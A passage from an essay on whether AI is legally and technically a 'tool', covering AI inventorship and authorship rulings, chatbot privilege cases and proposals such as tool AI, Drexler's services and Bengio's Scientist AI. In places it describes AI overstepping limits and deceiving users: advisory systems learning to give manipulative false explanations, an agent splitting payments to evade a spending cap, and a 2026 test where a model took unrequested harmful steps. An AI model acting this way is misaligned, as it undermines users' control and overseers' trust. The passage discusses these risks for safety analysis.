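Thaler also noted that South Africa had granted patents with DABUS as the inventor. The Federal Circuit replied that the South African office was not interpreting the American statute. DABUS was the same program in both countries, so its legal status depended on more than its capabilities.

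### When AI supplies the whole solution

In its first guidance on AI, from February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) used the test that courts apply to decide which of several people count as joint inventors. It withdrew this approach in November 2025. Because an AI system is not a person, the test doesn't apply when one person works with AI, and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. The USPTO compares AI to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases. It accepts that AI may "generate ideas", but calls it a tool of the human who conceived the invention.

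Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to grant patents more readily, not to a change in the law.

Laboratory equipment is an odd comparison for AI, which can generate ideas. The guidance also cites a better precedent, the Supreme Court's 1853 ruling on Samuel Morse's telegraph. The court held that an inventor may get information from books or conversations with experts and still be the inventor. But Morse still had to work out how to turn that information into a telegraph, whereas a person who uses AI may have nothing left to work out.

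Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a coating that stops ice forming on wind turbine blades. The AI replies with a full recipe, including the ingredients, their proportions and the temperature at which the coating sets. Technicians mix it, and it works the first time.

The engineer started with only a goal and got the complete idea of the coating from the answer. The guidance doesn't state the result in such a case, but its definition suggests that no human conceived the coating. If so, the company has no inventor to name and can't get a valid patent. It could try to keep the recipe secret, but it couldn't use a patent to stop a competitor who worked it out.

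A lawyer for the company might reply that the engineer meets the guidance's test, having "possessed knowledge" of every part of the invention after reading the answer. But if reading the answer carefully counted as inventing, it would be hard to explain why someone who read a colleague's notebook shouldn't get a patent on the colleague's idea.

The engineer would have a much better claim if the first recipe cracked in the cold, the engineer found by experiment that a different resin solved the problem, and the company sought a patent on the improved version. A human would then have conceived at least the part that made it work.

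In practice, the company might well get a patent on the original recipe too. The USPTO presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors, and an examiner would not normally see the engineer's chat with the AI. The chat would probably come out only if the company sued a competitor, whose lawyers could ask for it. Thaler lost because he told the office that no human had invented anything. Someone in his position who didn't mention this might have succeeded, but would have had to swear that they were the original inventor.

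### A picture without an author

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the words of a story or the lines of a drawing, but not the idea itself. Thaler tested copyright law too, by applying to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner.

The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The court reasoned from the Copyright Act as a whole. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights, and the owner must sign any transfer. These rules make little sense for a machine, and wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that authors use.

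The court also wrote that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything" while explaining the rule that joint authors must intend to combine their work. Nobody had presented evidence about what the Creativity Machine could or couldn't intend, so the sentence isn't a finding about AI. The court added that none of these human features was essential by itself. Childless people can be authors, and so could married women in the nineteenth century, when the law barred them from owning their copyrights.

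The court also relied on a 1978 report by a commission that Congress had set up. The commission called the computer "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that can do only what a person directs it to do. This is a poor description of an AI agent that works for hours on a vague instruction, but the court used the report as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" when it passed the Act in 1976, and it is still good evidence of that.

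Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but the court didn't rule on this because he had raised it too late. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The denial left the ruling in place but didn't endorse its reasons.

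The outcome affects few people directly, because hardly anyone wants to name a machine as the author. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, predicts that the rule will have little practical effect because whoever used the AI can be named as the author instead. The Copyright Office, however, asks what that person contributed.

### Why a prompt is usually not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) distinguishes between AI that assists a creator and AI that replaces one. A film studio can use AI to remove a crowd from a shot, and a songwriter can ask a chatbot for ideas before writing a song, without losing any copyright. If the AI makes the expressive choices, the Office looks more closely at what the person did. The distinction depends on how people use a system, not on the system itself, whereas the patent office calls AI a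 tool in every case.

The Office concluded that, with the systems then available, writing a prompt did not by itself make someone an author. It compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. A court had held that an organisation that commissioned a sculpture did not become an author by giving detailed suggestions, because the suggestions were only ideas.

To show the difference between an idea and its expression, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different picture. Many pictures would have fitted the prompt, and the person who wrote it had not chosen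 among them.

Many people revise a prompt dozens of times until they like the result. The US Copyright Office thinks this doesn't make them the author, because copyright doesn't reward effort and each new attempt leaves the result to chance again. Choosing the best result isn't enough either. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to looking in a gallery for a picture of an elephant at sunset, where finding the right picture doesn't make the visitor its author.

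One objection is that the Supreme Court accepted photographs as works of authorship in 1884, even though photographers don't control everything in their pictures. The Copyright Office replies that a photographer chooses the angle and the exposure, and that Jackson Pollock chose his colours and threw the paint himself, even if he couldn't predict every splash. It judges authorship by how much the person controls, not how well they can predict the result. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should already count as authorship.

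The Office accepts that it may have to change its conclusion if AI systems give users more control. Holtgrave's painter, who learned to handle a robot as surely as a brush, would have a strong claim to copyright. But a system that rewrites its user's prompt before making the picture gives the user even less control.

People can also protect what they add themselves. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI turn the drawing into a realistic image. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result, such as the outline of the mask, but not the lighting and shadows the AI added.

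These rules are a problem for the tool view, which expects people to keep deciding what AI is for. The engineer who wanted an ice-proof coating made that decision, and so does a person who asks for a picture of a cat. But they may not qualify for a patent or a copyright, because under American law, choosing the goal is not enough. People could therefore stay in charge of AI and still lose their legal standing as inventors and authors.

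### Two rulings on chatbots and lawsuits

Two further rules let people withhold certain material from the other side in a legal dispute. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled differently on whether these rules cover exchanges with a chatbot.

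Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write about 31 documents on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that prosecutors could read them. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a lawsuit against a company, had used ChatGPT and refused to hand over records of her AI use. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that she didn't have to.

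| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| User | A criminal defendant whose lawyers had not told him to use AI | A civil plaintiff acting as her own lawyer |
| Attorney-client privilege | None | Not decided |
| Work-product protection | None | Yes |
| Description of the AI | A third party | "tools, not persons" |

What a chatbot is had only a limited effect on the result of either case in the last row, though the row may suggest otherwise. Rakoff's first reason for denying attorney-client privilege was that Claude isn't a lawyer, which is true whether it is a tool or a third party. Some commentators had compared using Claude to typing in a word processor. He replied that word-processing files aren't automatically privileged either, and that privilege requires a trusting relationship between people.

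Treating Claude as a third party mattered more to his second reason, that the exchanges weren't confidential. But much of that argument concerned Anthropic, the company behind Claude, whose privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to government authorities. The argument would have been much weaker if Heppner had run a model on his own laptop that sent nothing to any company.

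Rakoff denied work-product protection because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. He added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional assisting a lawyer, and attorney-client privilege can cover such a professional's work. So the software's legal role could depend on whether the lawyers told Heppner to use it.

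In the Michigan case, "tools, not persons" was one of several reasons for the ruling. The company had filed its request after the deadline, and Patti found the material irrelevant or, at best, not worth the trouble of producing. Warner could also claim work-product protection herself, and would have lost it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. ChatGPT was not her opponent, so Patti could have reached the same result even if it had been a person.

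According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), a federal court in Colorado also ruled that a litigant in a civil case did not lose work-product protection merely by using a public AI tool. Commentators disagree about the New York ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it by arguing that a chatbot takes part in a conversation. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that a defendant who uses an AI translator could lose attorney-client privilege. Their example is a good reason to focus on what the AI does for the client, since a translator helps a client talk to a lawyer whether the translator is a person or a program.

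### Whose thinking the law protects

Patti agreed with Warner that the company was really asking for her "thought process", and he protected it. If she had asked ChatGPT for the weakest point in her case and it had found one she had never noticed, the court would probably have protected that answer too, by the same reasoning, as part of her thinking, even though she hadn't thought of it. By contrast, the law may credit nobody with the recipe for the ice-proof coating, because the AI worked it out.

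Long before AI, copyright law credited some works to authors who hadn't created them. When an employee draws a picture as part of the job, the law treats the company as the author. The D.C. Circuit explained that a human still has to create the work before the law transfers the author's rights to the employer.

When judges and officials call AI a tool, they are deciding which people get the credit and which must answer for the result. The engineer who signs a patent application is responsible for its truth, and Heppner had to face the consequences of what he told Claude. *Thaler v. Vidal* is therefore not evidence that machines don't invent, since the judges assumed that one had. A legislature could make AI a legal person, a possibility Harari has raised, without changing anything the software can do. Official guidance could also go on comparing AI to laboratory equipment even if software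 started producing every idea in every patent application.

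## Proposals to build AI that stays a tool

Some researchers want to build AI that leaves action to people however capable it becomes, which a patent office cannot ensure by calling AI a tool. Since 2012, researchers have debated whether this "tool AI" would be safe and whether it could compete with AI that acts by itself.

### Karnofsky's two steps

The argument started with a review of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. People kept asking GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky helped run, about the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute simply assumed a superhuman AI would be an agent.

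Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can change the settings or ignore the advice. Deceiving the user would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought a far more intelligent system could work the same way. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the instruction to act.

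One objection was that a tool might need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what people should collect next. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, so even the original proposal relied partly on measures outside the software.

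### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that much of the danger lies in calculating a good plan, before anyone decides whether to carry it out.

He used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Researchers took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods and running them on computers. An AI that was better than people at problems like this would also have to do original research and write its own programs before it reported anything.

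People may also be unable to check the AI's report. Suppose the AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't tell how the protein will fold just by reading the sequence. Biologists could make the protein and examine its structure in a laboratory, which takes time, or use AlphaFold to predict it, which means trusting a second machine. If programmers instead reward the AI for plans whose results people like, then even an AI that only gives advice may learn to give false explanations that get people to act in the way that scores best.

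Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, and trading programs place orders without someone approving each one. In his view, programmers mostly involve people where the machine can't yet do something.

A tool could still be less dangerous than an agent, because a person who sees its plan can at least refuse it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what requiring a person's approval achieves. The benefit probably depends on the person, since a user who accepts every recommendation gets the same result an agent would have produced, but later.

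### Why tools lose to agents

In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen gave a different reason for doubting the proposal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AI would lose to agents even if it were perfectly safe. (The "want" is figurative, because the pressure comes from people who profit from better systems.)

Branwen's economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose an AI needs one second for each of the 100 steps in a task, and a person needs two minutes to read and approve each step. The AI alone finishes in under two minutes. With approval, the task takes about three hours and 20 minutes. An AI ten times as fast would shorten the supervised task by only 90 seconds, so the person's share of the delay grows as the AI gets faster. A business that drops the approval can outcompete one that keeps it, at least while mistakes do little harm.

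The technical argument is less obvious. Branwen thinks agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can apply the same ability to its own thinking and learning. It can choose:

- how long to work on a problem and which calculations to try
- which examples to learn from
- how to set up its own training and design
- when to consult a database, run another program or collect new data

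A system can need far fewer examples if it chooses each one after seeing the last result. Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within a degree. If all the test temperatures are fixed in advance, covering the range takes about 1,000 tests. A system that chooses as it goes can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes only ten tests.

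Branwen concludes that a world of tool AIs would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would get systems that act faster and think better.

Both halves of the argument have limits. In the first example, a person could approve the plan once instead of checking 100 steps, and the whole task would take less than four minutes. In the second, a person could carry out the ten tests that the system recommends. Human involvement becomes impractical when the system makes thousands of small choices. But many of those choices stay inside the computer, and a program can choose which page of a digital library to read next without access to a bank account. The last item on the list is more worrying, because a system that has learned to run programs and collect data can use those skills elsewhere.

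### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a way to get very broad abilities without building one general agent. His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services.

His clearest example is translation. A very good translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text. If developers optimise it for quality and cost, it will use that knowledge only to translate. It also doesn't need to improve itself, because separate services do the development and testing. AI as a whole could therefore improve quickly while each product stayed stable long enough for people to test it. Developers would limit each system by restricting its task, information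 and computing resources.

Drexler also argued that developers could address the worry about manipulative advice by optimising advice for the results it would bring if the client followed it, without rewarding the system for persuading the client. They could score a financial adviser program, for instance, on the returns on each option rather than on the number of clients it persuades. He conceded that competition might still favour programs with more appealing messages.

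He also accepted part of Branwen's economic argument, that speed can push people to hand over tactical decisions on a battlefield or in a market. But he expected little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people can evaluate the advice. So far, people who use coding agents have behaved much as he expected, approving nearly every step but rejecting many of the plans.

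A common objection is that Drexler underestimated the demand for general agents, which he thought offered no compelling value beyond what AI services provide. A business owner who knows what to ask for may be happy with services, but someone who just wants more money would probably prefer an agent that can work out how to earn it and do so.

The technology also developed differently from how he pictured it. One language model can now translate a letter, write a program and answer a medical question. A company can still confine it to translation by giving it only texts to translate. But unlike a specialised translator, which could not run a business even if asked, the model is a general system, and an engineer can remove the restriction in minutes.

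The hardest problem is that services can combine to form an agent. A service that makes plans, another that writes code and a third that checks the results will together pursue a goal if someone connects them in a loop. Drexler wrote that researchers needed to study how to avoid such behaviour. He also warned that services could help people build dangerous agents.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited computer scientists, wants to keep agency out of the central system from the start of its training. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported that he launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero is based on the idea that an AI can understand the world, no matter how deeply, without preferring one outcome to another.

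In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe a system that proposes explanations for what it observes and estimates how likely each one is. They want scientists to use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. They also want it to act as a guardrail, estimating the harm an AI agent's next action could do and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

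A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described how to train the central part, the Predictor, and gave a mathematical argument for its safety.

Training starts with rewriting the data. An ordinary language model trained on "I don't want anyone to switch me off" learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor would instead be given a record that a particular person wrote those words on a particular date. It would have to explain why someone might write them, without learning to produce similar sentences. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs would enter the data as facts.

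The Predictor's training must also not depend on how its answers affect the world. Suppose a system predicts that a bank will fail, customers read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the system for being right, they would be training it to make predictions that come true because it made them. Bengio's group prevents this by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset. The Predictor can still predict the effects of publishing an answer, but those effects never influence the training run that produced the Predictor.

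The guardrail then decides whether to release each answer by comparing the predicted risk of harm if the system answers with the risk if it stays silent. It measures both in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If silence carries a 1% risk and answering a 5% risk, the log-odds are about −4.6 and −2.9, a difference of roughly 1.65. With a threshold of 1 for this difference, the system withholds the answer. If answering carried a 2% risk, the difference would be about 0.7 and the system would answer.

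This works only if the Predictor estimates harm honestly. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

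They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many mistakes in the same direction. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 independent checks, each with a one in ten chance of wrongly approving it, it would pass them all once in 10²⁰ attempts. But the checks would not be independent if one hidden process in the Predictor caused all the errors. The group argues that training gives such a process no direct advantage, so C should also be small. This argument is plausible but is not a measurement of C, and the group admits that the Predictor could contain beliefs it can't put into words. The paper also gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished method.

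Even a perfectly honest Predictor could become part of an agent. Somebody could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. The proof does not cover such agents or people who deliberately misuse the system. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security measures and laws. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats the Predictor as one part of a larger safety system. For example, when an agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the possible harm, while independent checks and operational controls guard against the Predictor's mistakes.

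### Limits set by law, by researchers and by companies

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would start with the law to keep AI a tool. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. Aguirre wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car, for example, has autonomy but does only one job, and AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein structures but pursues no goals in the world.

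He proposes enforcing this by capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. Developers would also face strict legal liability for systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for other systems. Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, and large data centres are hard to hide. But the caps would need regular revision, because better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations.

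Weston and Foerster's plan for co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, contains no ban and relies on what researchers choose to build. They write that people should always remain a necessary part of decision-making, yet they expect success to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, and so could continue the research without people. Tests of how well a model works with people would also need careful design, because if they scored only the final result, a laboratory could do well by letting the AI do everything while a person watched.

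Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, applies to the company's own models. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around a rule. An agent that reaches a spending limit while booking a hotel should stop and tell the user rather than split the payment to get under the limit. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

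| Proposal | What the system may not do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Carry out the plans it calculates | Programmers leave out the instruction to act |
| AI services | Go beyond its assigned task | Restricted information and resources, and testing before release |
| Scientist AI | Learn from the effects of its own answers, or release answers with too high a predicted risk | The training method and the guardrail |
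| *Keep the Future Human* | Combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Caps on computing power, and legal liability |
| Co-improvement | Nothing specific | Researchers' choice of what to build and test |
| Microsoft's draft code | Resist shutdown, or break a rule to finish a task | Microsoft's own training and policies |

Only Aguirre's limits would bind a developer who disagreed with them. Bengio's group and Karnofsky also see a need for outside enforcement, but their designs don't provide it. Microsoft could drop its code if customers preferred a less restrictive competitor.

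### What companies sold instead

In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune reported that they can also do this without waiting for a request each time. By early December anyone who paid $20 a month could use one.

A Dot that drafted emails and left the user to send them would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The Dot that people can buy also performs his second step by sending them. The user still supplies the general purpose, such as keeping up with correspondence, but the agent may decide that this means declining an invitation. Drexler also expected agents to exist as products, but he pictured them with limited tasks. The tasks of an agent with access to someone's mailbox, calendar and credit card are much less clearly limited.

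In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took harmful steps that nobody had asked for. The user's purpose therefore can't explain everything an agent does, although people who defend such products as tools often say that AI only carries out that purpose. The test doesn't prove that the model had desires of its own, since a system can pursue an assigned goal by means its user would never have accepted. But such behavior makes it harder to justify holding the user responsible, because the user doesn't choose each action as they would each blow of a hammer. Someone who connects an agent to a mailbox may learn what it did only when a reply arrives.

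### Impossible, or only unprofitable?

Branwen's economic prediction has largely held. Companies sell agents, people pay for them, and users of coding agents have given up most step-by-step approval. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control, also think approving every action is too burdensome. But people have kept more control over plans than they would if only speed mattered.

The technical prediction has partly held. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason for longer on hard problems, search for information and run programs. These models complete more tasks and also answer difficult questions better, as Branwen expected. However, language models first acquired much of their broad knowledge by predicting existing human-written text, without taking any actions. Learning from fixed data has achieved more than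 the essay implied, and the success of Scientist AI depends on it achieving still more.

Tool AI may be possible despite market pressure for agents, because laws can restrict what companies sell. Most countries require prescriptions for many medicines, even though drug companies would sell more without them. But voluntary restraint is unlikely to last for routine work, where an agent saves time and its mistakes do little harm. A company that keeps its AI a tool for such work will lose customers unless its competitors are required to do the same.

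Such rules would be harder to enforce than prescriptions. Anyone with a capable model can turn it into an agent with a short program that carries out its suggestions and feeds back the results. It may therefore be easier to regulate the places where an agent's actions take effect. A bank could refuse any payment above a certain sum until the account holder confirmed it, whichever AI had requested it. Requests for approval would have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. A company could test whether its staff did by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse, in a copy of the system where approving it would do no harm.

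Researchers could test whether a system that never acts can match one that does by building a Scientist AI and an agent with the same computing budget. They could compare the two on forecasts and experiment design, with people carrying out the experiments in both cases. If the Scientist AI did about as well, the remaining obstacle to tool AI would be the time spent waiting for people. If it did much worse, a rule requiring tool AI would also mean giving up some discoveries an agent could have made.
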